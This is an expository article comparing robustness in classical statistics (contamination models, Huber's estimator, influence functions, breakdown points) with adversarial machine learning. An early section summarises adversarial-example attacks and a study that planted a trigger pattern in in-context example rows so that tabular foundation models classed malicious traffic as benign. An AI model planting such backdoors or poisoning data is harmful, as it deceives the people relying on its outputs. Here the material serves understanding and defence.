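# Robustness in classical statistics and in machine learning: contamination models, influence functions and worst-case risk compared

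## Two things called robustness, and the terms needed to compare them

In both statistics and machine learning, a method is robust if it still gives usable results when some of its data are wrong or unusual. The two fields formalize this idea differently, and a method can be robust in one sense but not the other. Robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s, mostly concerns bad values in the data used to compute an estimate. Adversarial machine learning, the study of learned models under attack, mostly concerns small changes to the inputs of a trained model.

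A clerk records the heights of ten adults in centimetres: 158, 162, 165, 168, 171, 173, 176, 179, 183 and 188. The mean is 172.3. If the clerk types 288 for the tallest person, the mean rises to 182.3, higher than eight of the ten heights. If the clerk types 1880 instead, the mean is 341.5. As Diakonikolas and Kane point out in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a single outlier can spoil the mean by any amount. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth heights, stays at 172 in all three cases.

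The usual example of the other problem is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied small changes to an input that an attacker picks to do the most damage. They found that several kinds of model, including neural networks, give wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), reports that the classifier's output is "panda" at 57.7% for the original photograph and "gibbon" at 99.3% for the altered copy, although people cannot see any difference between the two. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes a golden retriever that is classified as a "cabbage butterfly" after the same kind of change. In that case, the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance and had access to the network's derivatives with respect to the pixels. None of these attacks requires tampering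 with the training data.

### Samples, estimators and risk

A distribution assigns probabilities to the values that data can take. A sample is a finite list of values drawn from that distribution, normally assumed to be independent. The ten heights are a sample, and the statistician wants to know the mean height of the whole population, which is a property of the distribution. *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Bahng and Zhang (2026), adds the complication that defines the field, which is that an adversary may corrupt some of the sample. The question is then what one can still learn from the rest.

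An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. Statisticians often treat it as a function T of a whole distribution F. For the mean, T(F) = ∫ x dF(x). For the median, T(F) is the value with half the probability on each side. A sample of n observations defines its own distribution, the empirical distribution F_n, which puts weight 1/n on each observation. The estimate is then T(F_n), and the target is T(P), where P is the true distribution. Statisticians can then represent corrupted data as another distribution F near P and ask how far T(F) may lie from T(P).

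Machine learning usually starts instead from a loss ℓ(θ, z), a number that grows with how badly a model with parameters θ does on one data point z. The risk is the expected loss, R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ, z)]. Since P is unknown, training, or fitting, means choosing the θ that minimises the average loss over the sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i). The mean is a model fitted this way, with squared distance to the data point as the loss, and the median is another, with absolute distance. For an image classifier, z is an input x together with its correct label y, θ can contain millions of numbers, and the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Test data are points not used in training, on which the trained model's risk is measured.

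### Before the fit and after it

Data pass through four stages, and trouble can enter in two places:

```
true            observed           fitted
distribution --> data        -->   model    -->   deployment
              ^                              ^
      errors before fitting          shifts after fitting
```

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, base their comparison of the two fields on this timeline. Under what they call data contamination, the observed data come from a distorted distribution, but the deployment environment follows the true one. Under distributional shift, the observed data come from the true distribution, but the deployment environment differs. They also list overfitting, where the only problem is that the sample is too small to represent P. A statistician facing contamination tries to undo the distortion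 after it has happened, while one expecting a shift must commit to a model before it happens.

Contamination and shifts can both occur without malice. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) attributes contamination to causes ranging from a data curator's mistakes to deliberate poisoning of training data. As an example of a shift, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thai clinics because the lighting there was poor.

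*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists the names security researchers use for attacks at these two places. Attacks during training are "causative", and poisoning is one type. Attacks on a finished model are "evasion" attacks, a type of "exploratory" attack, and they produce adversarial examples like the panda.

Some recent models make the timeline harder to apply. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two pretrained models for tabular data, take a set of labelled example rows at the moment of use and predict new rows from them without further fitting. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) worked with network traffic records and planted an artificial trigger pattern, with the label "benign", in 10 of the 2,000 example rows. When they put the same trigger on malicious traffic, TabPFN-2.5 classed about 96% of it as benign and TabICL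 more than 99%, on average over five runs. All of this happened in deployment, but the example rows played the role of training data in an ordinary model, and only 0.5% of them were corrupted, so the case belongs with contamination. It is safer to classify such cases by the role the data play than by when the data arrive.

### Four questions for any claim of robustness

The word alone carries little information. Freiesleben and Grote note that it is missing from the indexes of three standard machine-learning textbooks, and they propose to treat robustness as a relation: some target stays stable, to within a tolerance, under a specified range of changes to something else. Put as questions, with the usual answer from each field:

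| | Robust statistics | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What may change? | A share ε of the observations, each to any value at all | Every input, each by a distance of at most r |
| When? | Before fitting | After fitting |
| What measures the change? | The share of false data | The length of the move |
| What counts as harm? | An estimate far from T(P) | A wrong answer, or a high loss, on the altered input |

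The harms in the last row affect different data. A typing error in the height records leads to wrong conclusions about a deployment population whose heights nobody mistyped. The classifier gets the altered panda itself wrong, but still handles untouched photographs as well as before. That row also depends on tolerance, which Freiesleben and Grote would set much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

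Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, argues that a defence against one kind of attack need not help with another. Training on perturbed inputs can make a classifier more robust around each point yet leave a planted pattern in the training set undetected, and removing outliers guarantees nothing about how the classifier behaves near a given image. This follows from what each method covers, but it establishes only that such failures are possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often they occur with real methods.

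When the data change and how the change is measured are separate questions, although the table's columns make them look like one. University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a lecture for a course on corruption in machine learning, separates training time from test time. It also separates gross corruption, where a fraction of the points can become anything, from constrained corruption, where possibly all the points have changed but only in some restricted way. All four combinations occur. For example, a tape measure that reads slightly long causes constrained corruption of the training data, while a deployed model that meets a few inputs unlike anything in its training data faces something close to gross corruption at test time. Classical robust statistics mostly studies gross corruption at training time, and machine learning mostly studies constrained corruption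 at test time. Much of the confusion between the two traditions arises because they differ on both questions at once.

That lecture, like Diakonikolas and Kane, also requires a description of the clean data, which the table omits. Without one, they argue, nobody can tell a corrupted point from a genuine but extreme one. The figure of 288 cm is an obvious mistake only because people already know roughly how tall adults are. Adversarial examples also depend on an assumption, that the small change leaves the correct answer the same. If a change of size r really could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, "gibbon" would be the right output. Zhao therefore calls the ball of allowed changes around an input a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states the assumption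 explicitly for its own small perturbations. It also corrects the common misunderstanding that adversarial changes must be invisible, since the definition requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake.

### Three distances between distributions

Saying that F lies near P requires a distance between distributions, and in both fields much depends on which distance is chosen. The clearest definitions use couplings. A coupling pairs up the mass of two distributions. Formally, it is a joint distribution for two variables A and B in which A on its own follows the first distribution and B on its own follows the second. For two lists of ten equally weighted points, the simplest couplings match each point on one list with one point on the other. Many couplings exist, and each distance uses the one that makes the two distributions look most alike.

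- Total variation distance is the smallest possible value of Pr[A ≠ B]. It is the least share of the mass that has to change, and how far that mass goes makes no difference.
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible value of E‖A − B‖, the average distance that mass must travel.
- W∞ is the smallest r for which some coupling keeps ‖A − B‖ ≤ r with probability 1. It limits the longest move and ignores how many points make it.

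Two different errors could affect the ten heights. The clerk could type 288 for 188, which moves one point by 100 cm, or the tape measure could read 0.1 cm too high, which moves all ten points by 0.1 cm.

| | One height moves by 100 | All heights move by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 10 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 100 | 0.1 |
| Change in the mean | 10 | 0.1 |

In total variation, the typing error is small, while the tape measure's error has the maximum value of 1 because none of the original values remain. In both Wasserstein distances, the typing error is the larger of the two. Diakonikolas and Kane give an equivalent definition of total variation that helps explain the value of 1. They define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The set of whole numbers has probability 1 under the true heights and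 probability 0 under the tape measure's heights, which all end in .1.

(The word "smallest" in these definitions is doing something. Suppose the clerk had typed 271 for 171, in the middle of the list. W∞ would then be 83, because the best coupling pairs 171 with 173, 173 with 176 and so on up the list, and only the last step, from 188 to 271, is long.)

The mean can never shift by more than the Wasserstein distance, because |E A − E B| ≤ E|A − B| for any coupling. Total variation gives no such limit. With 1880 in place of 288, the total variation distance is still 0.1, but the mean is off by 169.2. The mean is therefore robust to the tape measure's errors but not to the clerk's. Diakonikolas and Kane also warn that an algorithm built to withstand small errors everywhere may fail when there are a few large outliers, and they regard the problem of small errors as one of numerical stability.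 Converting the heights to metres divides both Wasserstein distances by 100 but leaves total variation unchanged.

Each field's usual answer to the third question corresponds to one of these distances. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an adversary who may remove a share ε of the probability mass and put the same amount back anywhere can reach exactly the distributions within total variation ε of the true one. Huber contamination, in which the observed distribution is a mixture of P and arbitrary bad data, produces a subset of these. An adversary who may move every point by at most r stays within W∞ distance r, and adversarial risk is the expected loss when such an adversary picks the worst move for each test input. This pairing of fields with distances is mostly a habit. In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) observe that robust statistics has traditionally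 stuck to total variation, although data can go wrong in other ways, such as through systematic measurement error. They work out robust estimation under both total variation and Wasserstein corruption.

### The letters ε and r

Let ε be the contamination fraction, the share of the data that arbitrary values may replace, and let r be the perturbation radius, the distance by which a data point or an input may move. ε is a pure number between 0 and 1, while r has the units of the data and depends on how length is measured. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel by r is less constrained than one who may change the whole image by r in Euclidean distance. Some attacks do not fix r in advance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes attacks that maximize harm within a given radius from attacks that look for the smallest change that produces an error.

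Published papers do not keep to these letters. For the height records, "ε = 0.1" could mean that a tenth of the data is false or that every value has moved by a tenth of a centimetre, depending on the paper's notation. Zhao uses ε for the radius when he defines adversarial examples and, later in the same chapter, for the contaminated share in Huber contamination (with a variant of the letter for a privacy parameter in between). Nassiri and colleagues use ε for the radius and p for the share of poisoned rows. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* and *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) use η for the share, but the University of Washington lecture uses it for random noise. Blanchet and colleagues' survey uses δ for the radius of a ball of distributions, whereas much of the work on adversarial examples uses it for the perturbation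 itself.

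## Contaminated data and the estimators built for it, 1953 to 1971

The word "robustness" entered statistics as a property of tests. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) traces what may be its first appearance to a 1953 article by George Box on non-normal data, which do not follow the bell curve most standard methods assume. Some common tests work almost as well on such data, and Box called this property robustness. He pointed out that tests for equal variances lack it, and wrote that he would sacrifice some of a test's power to detect differences to have it. *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) later defined a robust procedure as one whose answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Such departures include typing errors and the error from a tape measure that reads slightly long.

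### Two observations in a thousand

John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, extended the idea from tests to estimates. A method can have the right error rate and still waste data, and Tukey argued in 1960 that this waste deserved at least as much attention as the error rate. Statisticians measure this waste by efficiency. An estimate that is half as efficient as another needs twice as many observations to be equally precise.

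Tukey's example, which Kafadar quotes, compares two measures of spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, while the mean deviation is the average distance. On strictly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, a point that Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, recalls Ronald Fisher stressing in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Tukey then mixed in a little of a second normal population with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. He asked readers whether the 88% would rise, fall or stay the same, and told them to think long and carefully before turning over two pages.

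It rises, very quickly. Tukey printed 1.8% as the share of the wider population at which the mean deviation draws level, and Peter Huber later corrected this to 0.18%, or about two observations in a thousand. With ε as the contamination fraction, the relative efficiency in large samples is

¼ [3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1]

which gives these values:

| ε | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation |
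|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.0018 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 144% |
| 0.05 | 203% |
| 0.1 | 190% |

The standard deviation loses precision because of the 80 in the formula. Its precision depends on the fourth powers of the observations, and the average fourth power in the wider population is 81 times that in the narrower one. At ε = 0.0018, contamination raises the variance of the mixture by only 1.4% but raises the average fourth power by 14%.

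Nobody looking at a thousand observations would notice two like these. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, regards this as Tukey's decisive contribution, because people detect gross non-normality anyway and the practical danger comes from non-normality that is hard to see.

Contamination also makes the ordinary mean less efficient, though the effect is smaller. Hampel gives the mean's efficiency at ε = 0.1 as about 70%, while a mean taken after dropping the top and bottom 6% of the sample stays above about 95% for every ε up to 0.1. He also ranks the mean below the median at ε = 0.1, but the usual large-sample formulas give both a variance of 1.80/n. Contamination of 10% is realistic. Hampel cites a spot check of medical data in a clinic that found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings with 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. He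 concludes that 5–10% wrong values are "the rule rather than the exception".

### Huber's worst case

Tukey's mixtures contained only one kind of bad data. He conceded that contaminated distributions are a "thin representation" of non-normality, although they explore its most important area (quoted in Stigler 2010). Huber took up the problem of contaminated data during a research fellowship at Berkeley, and in 1964 he published "Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter", which gives a solution for a whole family of contaminating distributions. In his introduction to the paper, Hampel (1992) calls it the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

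Each observation is an unknown centre ξ plus an error, and the errors follow

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is known, and H can be any distribution symmetric about zero. An observation is therefore good with probability 1 − ε and may be almost anything otherwise. This is Huber contamination with the normal distribution as P and one restriction on H.

Huber looked for the best estimate among what he called M-estimators. The statistician picks a function ρ and takes as the estimate the T that minimises Σρ(x_i − T). Equivalently, T solves Σψ(x_i − T) = 0, where ψ is the derivative of ρ. Squares give the mean and absolute values the median. One can read ψ(t) as the pull that an observation at distance t exerts on the estimate. For symmetric F and reasonably smooth ψ, as *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) sets out, √n(T − ξ) approaches a normal distribution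 with mean zero and variance

A(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ²] / (E_F[ψ′])².

The problem is now a game in which the statistician chooses ψ to make A small and an imagined opponent responds with the H that makes A largest. Huber judges each ψ by this largest value of A.

The mean loses badly. It has ψ(t) = t, so A = (1 − ε) + εE_H[x²], and the opponent can raise this without limit by spreading H out. Capping the pull at some value k prevents that, because no bad observation can then add more than k² to the average in the numerator. But a low cap also discards information from the good observations. Huber's loss behaves like the mean's in the middle and like the median's in the tails:

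ρ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 for |t| > k.

Its derivative ψ(t) equals t between −k and k, −k below that interval and k above it. The opponent does best against it by putting all of H outside the interval, where ψ has its maximum size, k, for every bad observation. A does not depend on how far outside the interval those observations lie.

The right k comes from looking for a pair of choices that neither side wants to change. One of the opponent's best answers is a distribution F₀ for which Huber's estimate is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the most precise one available in large samples. Write φ for the standard normal density. F₀ has density (1 − ε)φ(x) in the middle and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) beyond k on either side. Its total mass must be 1. The middle holds (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails together hold (1 − ε)·2φ(k)/k, so

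2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.1111. At k = 1.14, φ(k) is 0.2083 and Φ(−k) is 0.1271, so the left-hand side is 0.3655 − 0.2543 = 0.1112. The loss should therefore switch from quadratic to linear at about 1.14 standard deviations when a tenth of the data is bad. The threshold k grows without limit as ε approaches 0, where the estimate becomes the mean, and falls to 0 as ε approaches 1, where the estimate becomes the median.

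The worst-case distribution has exponential tails, which are heavier than the normal's but produce few values as extreme as a height of 1880 cm. Most of the bad values lie at distances from the center where good ones also occur, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Putting k = 1.14 into the formula for A, and doing the same for the mean and the median, gives the price and the benefit:

| | n × variance, clean normal data | n × variance, worst symmetric H at ε = 0.1 |
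|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Huber's estimate, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |

The estimator has 8% more variance than the mean on clean data, but its variance is bounded on contaminated data. The median's variance is also bounded, but using the median on clean data is equivalent to discarding over a third of the sample.

For the ten heights in the clerk's records, with the standard deviation taken as 10 cm, the cap is 11.4 cm and Huber's estimate is 172.1 cm. The shortest person, at 158 cm, and the tallest, at 188 cm, are both more than 11.4 cm from the estimate, so their pulls are capped at 11.4 in opposite directions and cancel. The estimate is therefore the mean of the other eight heights. Mistyping 188 as 288 or 1880 changes neither the tallest person's pull nor the estimate.

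Hampel tried a range of estimators on Cushny and Peebles's 1905 data on the effects of two sleeping drugs, which textbooks later copied as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten differences between the drugs lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58. A version of Huber's estimate gives 1.38, and all the alternatives to the mean fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, 0.70 to 2.46, is almost twice as long as the one Hampel found after trimming 20% of the data from each end, 0.87 to 1.79. These results don't prove that 1.58 is wrong, because someone may really have responded strongly enough to one of the drugs to produce the 4.6. Hampel deliberately left the medical background aside.

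Statisticians had long deleted values like the 4.6 informally, and Hampel thinks the habit probably prevented many large losses. But *Short course on robust statistics* warns that several outliers can mask one another, and recognising them takes a fairly robust estimate to begin with. Hampel also describes later simulations in which Tukey tested formal deletion rules. The rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when the bad values lay far from the rest, but considerably worse than many robust estimators when the data had only somewhat more mass in the flanks than a normal distribution.

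### What symmetry hides

Huber's variance result depends on H being symmetric. Bad observations are then as likely to fall a given distance below ξ as above it, so every estimate in the table still centres on ξ and contamination affects only the variance. Hampel says the assumption is there "for mathematical convenience". Many real errors are asymmetric, as when a clerk types an extra digit and makes a height larger.

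Lopsided errors create a bias, a gap between ξ and the value that the estimate approaches as the sample grows. For the mean the gap is ε times the mean of H, which has no limit. For the median it does have one. Set ξ = 0 and put all of H far to the right. To the left of any ordinary point b there is then only good data, with total mass (1 − ε)Φ(b), and the median is the b at which this mass equals ½:

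b₀ = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

No other H moves the median further to the right, since bad data to the left of b₀ would move it back. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives a shift of Φ⁻¹(0.556), or about 0.14 standard deviations, which is 1.4 cm if heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The shift becomes infinite at ε = ½, the median's breakdown point (the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far).

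If adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to an estimate, that estimate cannot guarantee a bias smaller than b₀. *Short course on robust statistics* proves this with two contaminated distributions. The first keeps the good density (1 − ε)φ(x) to the left of b₀ and replaces everything to the right with the mirror image of the left side. The mirror image lies above (1 − ε)φ(x) everywhere to the right of b₀, so the result is a case of Huber contamination. The second distribution is the first reflected about zero, which makes it symmetric about −b₀. The two distributions have the same shape and lie 2b₀ apart, so any such estimate differs by 2b₀ between them. The good data are centred at zero in both, so the estimate must be off by at least b₀ in one of them.

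Huber's estimate with k = 1.14 has a worst bias of about 0.17 at ε = 0.1, slightly more than the median's, but it has a lower variance. Which matters more depends on the sample size. Under the worst symmetric contamination, the standard error of Huber's estimate is 1.22/√n, which falls below 0.17 once n passes about 50. In a sample of thousands, lopsided errors are a much bigger concern than variance, and the variance criterion does not account for them.

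The sample mean still correctly estimates the mean of the observed distribution, but that mean is no longer ξ. Hampel argues that people rarely want the expected value of the observations "however wrong they be". They want a value for the bulk of the data, or for the normal distribution that the good data follow. He makes an exception for quantities such as income, where the extreme values are real and the average has to include them. For those, he knows no remedy except to take great care with the tails and otherwise "hope and pray".

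### Hampel's neighbourhoods

Huber's contamination model cannot describe the tape measure that adds r to every observation. The shift multiplies the density at x by e^(rx − r²/2), which drops below 1 − ε far enough to the left, however small r is. The model requires this factor to be at least 1 − ε everywhere, so no ε below 1 works. The model cannot describe rounding either, because rounded values lie on a grid and so have no smooth normal part.

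Huber knew that this model was narrow, and he also solved a version in which F may be any distribution whose cumulative probabilities differ from the normal ones by at most ε. At ε = 0.1, this allows every observation to shift by a quarter of a standard deviation. In the solution given in *Short course on robust statistics*, the loss changes a little near the centre and is still linear in the tails.

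Frank Hampel's definition of robustness, in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971), allows for both kinds of error. It uses the Prokhorov distance between distributions, named after the Russian mathematician Yuri Prokhorov. This distance is the smallest δ for which some coupling moves all but a share δ of the mass by at most δ. In a neighbourhood of radius δ, a share δ of the data can therefore move anywhere, and the rest can move by up to δ. In the notation used so far, ε and r both equal δ.

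For the ten heights, the Prokhorov distance treats the two errors alike:

| | One height moves by 100 cm | All heights move by 0.1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 1 |
| W∞ | 100 | 0.1 |
| Prokhorov | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The distance is still 0.1 if the clerk types 1880, and also if both errors happen together. (Using one number as a share and a length has an awkward side. In metres, the tape measure's error shrinks to 0.001 while the typing error stays at 0.1. Work from 2022 onwards splits the neighbourhood into two parts with separate limits.)

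An estimator is qualitatively robust at F if, for every η > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that moving the data's distribution by less than δ from F moves the distribution of the estimate by less than η, at every sample size. Hampel proved that an estimator is qualitatively robust if the estimate, as a function T of the distribution, is continuous in the relevant sense, so that T(G) approaches T(F) as G approaches F. The Prokhorov distance accounts for all the departures he had in mind, which his 1973 survey lists: rounding and other "local inaccuracies", gross errors such as misplaced decimal points, and models that were only approximations.

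The mean fails this test at every distribution, because corrupting even a tiny share of the data can change it by any amount. The standard deviation and the mean deviation, the winner of Tukey's contest, fail for the same reason. The median passes at the normal distribution. An opponent with budget δ does the most damage by moving the lowest share δ of the data far to the right and shifting the rest right by δ, which brings the median to δ + Φ⁻¹(½ + δ). This is 0.35 at δ = 0.1 and goes to zero with δ. Without the shift it would be 0.25, which is still more than the 0.14 found above because the opponent now chooses which observations to spoil, whereas Huber contamination spoils a random tenth. Huber's estimate also passes, so the test cannot rank it against the median. For such comparisons Hampel added numerical measures, mainly the influence function, which is the rate at which an estimate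 changes when a vanishing share of contamination is placed at a point.

The definition covered both small and large errors, but when estimating the centre of a list of numbers, whether an estimate counts as robust depends almost entirely on the large ones. If an estimate never falls when an observation rises, and shifts by the same amount as the data when all observations shift equally, then moving each observation by at most r moves the estimate by at most r. This is because the new estimate must lie between its values for the whole sample shifted down by r and up by r. The mean, the median and Huber's estimate with a fixed cut-off all meet these conditions. Small errors throughout the data therefore do only small harm, and a statistician who wants to improve on the mean has good reason to work on outliers.

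Hampel himself calls rounding "usually least harmful" in the 1973 survey, and among ways to make an estimator more robust, he ranks limiting the effect of gross errors ahead of limiting the effect of "wiggling" the data. He does mention that rounding causes slight inconveniences with the median. If a clerk rounds all heights to the nearest 5 cm, the median of a large sample will usually be a multiple of 5 cm too, so it can be off by up to 2.5 cm, while most of the rounding errors cancel in the mean.

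Research then concentrated on large errors. In 1970–71 Tukey, Huber, Hampel and others compared about 70 estimators of a distribution's centre by simulation at Princeton. Kafadar notes that they considered only departures from normality with long tails, which produce outliers. Huber recalls that it was hard to persuade Tukey to include a moderately long-tailed distribution, which Tukey thought too close to the normal to be worth including. Huber thinks this emphasis on heavy tails, together with a 1983 paper he co-wrote, later led some people to overrate methods that tolerate close to 50% bad data.

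## Influence function, local-shift sensitivity and breakdown point, 1968 to 1986

Hampel introduced his main numerical measures of robustness in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Work on them led to his 1986 textbook with Elvezio Ronchetti, Peter Rousseeuw and Werner Stahel. *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a page from the textbook that presents Huber's comparison of an estimator to a bridge. A small disturbance should have only a small effect on a bridge, which corresponds to qualitative robustness. An engineer also wants to know how far the bridge bends under a tiny load (the influence function) and how large a load makes it collapse (the breakdown point).

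### A derivative for estimators

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. The estimator is a function T of a distribution F. Replace a small share t of F with probability placed at a single point x, and divide the change in the estimate by t:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδ_x) − T(F)] / t,

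where δ_x is the distribution that always gives the value x.

For an M-estimator of the centre, T(F) is the value T that solves E_F[ψ(X − T)] = 0. Write T_t for the estimate on the contaminated distribution. It solves

(1 − t) E_F[ψ(X − T_t)] + t ψ(x − T_t) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to t and set t = 0. The left-hand term contributes −E_F[ψ(X − T)], which is zero by the definition of T, and also −E_F[ψ′(X − T)] times the derivative of T_t. The right-hand term contributes ψ(x − T). Since the derivative of T_t at t = 0 is the influence function,

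IF(x; T, F) = ψ(x − T) / E_F[ψ′(X − T)].

The influence function is therefore ψ, the pull of an observation, divided by a constant. The constant is the rate at which the opposing pull from the rest of the data grows as the estimate moves.

For the mean, ψ(t) = t and the influence function is x − T, which is unbounded. For the median, ψ is −1 below zero and +1 above it. This jump of 2 replaces the derivative of ψ, so the influence function is ±1/(2f(T)), where f(T) is the density of the data at the median. For a normal distribution, this is ±1.25 standard deviations.

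Adding an eleventh person to the ten heights makes t equal to 1/11. If the clerk records that person as 288 cm, the mean rises by (288 − 172.3)/11 = 10.5 cm. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the predicted rise in the median is 12.5/11 = 1.1 cm, and the actual rise is 1 cm, from 172 to 173. If the clerk records 1880 cm instead, the mean rises by 155 cm and the median still rises by 1 cm.

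### Gross errors and small shifts

Gross-error sensitivity, γ*, is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. It describes the worst place for a false observation. Local-shift sensitivity, λ*, is the steepest slope:

λ* = sup |IF(y) − IF(x)| / |y − x|, over all pairs x ≠ y.

Moving one observation in a sample of n from x to y changes the estimate by about (IF(y) − IF(x))/n, so λ* is the largest effect per unit of distance moved.

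At the standard normal distribution, the gross-error sensitivity γ* and local-shift sensitivity λ* of an estimator of the centre both have positive lower bounds. If all the data shift by a small amount a, the estimate must also shift by a. Its shift is a times the average slope of the influence function, so the average slope must be 1 and the steepest slope, λ*, is at least 1. The same shift changes the density at x by about a·xφ(x), which gives E[X·IF(X)] = 1. That expectation is at most γ*·E|X|, or 0.798γ*, so γ* is at least 1.25. The mean has the smallest possible λ* and the median the smallest possible γ*. No estimator has both, because the smallest λ* requires a linear influence function and the smallest γ* requires a step function.

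To balance efficiency against robustness, Hampel sought the most efficient estimator whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a given bound. At the normal distribution the solution is again Huber's estimate, which Huber had derived by solving a different problem, minimising the worst-case variance.

Local-shift sensitivity, λ*, is the classical measure closest to a small adversarial perturbation. Both concern the most damaging small change and take into account how far the data move, although λ* applies to data used for fitting. The median has infinite λ* because its influence function jumps at the centre. If 171 cm becomes 171.5 cm in the height records, the mean rises by 0.05 cm and the median by 0.25 cm. In a sample of a million heights, such a change in one value would hardly move the mean, but the median would still move with a middle observation until that observation reached its neighbour.

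Although the median has an infinite λ*, it moves by at most r when no observation moves further than r. It can move further when only the average distance is limited, because an adversary can then move some observations much more than others. With an average move of r standard deviations, the adversary can shift the mean by r and Huber's estimate with a cut-off of 1.345 by about 1.22r. The best attack on the median pushes the observations just below the target value past it, which shifts the median by about 2.24√r, or 0.22 standard deviations when r = 0.01. In the height records, where a standard deviation is about 10 cm, an average change of one millimetre would move the median of a large sample by 2.2 cm.

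Statisticians gave λ* less attention than γ* partly because the small errors they had in mind were rounding errors, which do not concentrate on the middle of the sample in this way. Huber's estimate also already has a λ* close to the minimum, so there was little to gain by working on λ*. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) returned to the slopes of ψ to measure what an adversary can do by moving every observation.

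Local-shift sensitivity mattered for rejecting outliers. A rule that keeps observations up to some distance from the estimate and deletes those beyond it has a jump in its influence function at the cut-off, so a tiny change in one value can have a large effect on the estimate. Hampel preferred a ψ that returns gradually to zero. In his example, an observation's pull on the estimate grows with its distance up to 2.5 median deviations, stays constant up to 4.5, and then declines to zero at 9.5. (The median deviation is the median distance of the observations from their median.) This ψ gives an estimate of 1.29 for the sleeping-drug data. The suspicious value of 4.6 lies 8.3 median deviations from the estimate, and its pull is about 0.6, compared with a maximum of 2.5.

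### How much bad data brings an estimate down

The influence function is a derivative, so it is useful only near the model at which it is taken. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he wanted to indicate how far from the model he could trust his linear approximations. The simplest measure he could think of was the distance to the nearest point where the estimator becomes infinite. He credits J. L. Hodges, who had studied the "tolerance of extreme values" in 1967, with a similar intuition.

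Hampel's version, published in 1971, is asymptotic. The breakdown point at F is the largest ε for which a single region K contains the estimate, with probability tending to 1 as the sample grows, whenever the data are drawn from a distribution G within Prokhorov distance ε of F. K must be closed and bounded and exclude some possible parameter values. This last condition matters for bounded parameters such as correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1 and which Hampel says he had explicitly in mind.

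David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, state it in current notation. For a sample X of n observations,

ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all samples X′ that differ from X in at most m observations. Neither a distribution nor a probability appears. For ten heights the mean has a breakdown point of 1/10 and the median 5/10. *Short course on robust statistics* counts the largest harmless number of changes instead, which gives 0 and 4/10. The difference disappears as n grows. Hampel himself never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition, because he thought different problems called for different ones.

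Huber's estimate with a fixed cut-off k also has a breakdown point of 1/2. The estimate is the value at which the observations' contributions sum to zero, and each contribution is at most k in size. Suppose m of the n observations are false. Their contributions total at most mk in size. If the estimate moved far beyond all the good observations, the n − m good ones would each contribute k with the same sign, for a total of (n − m)k. This exceeds mk when m is less than n/2, so the sum could not be zero. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved the value 1/2 for every symmetric loss whose derivative ψ is bounded and monotone.

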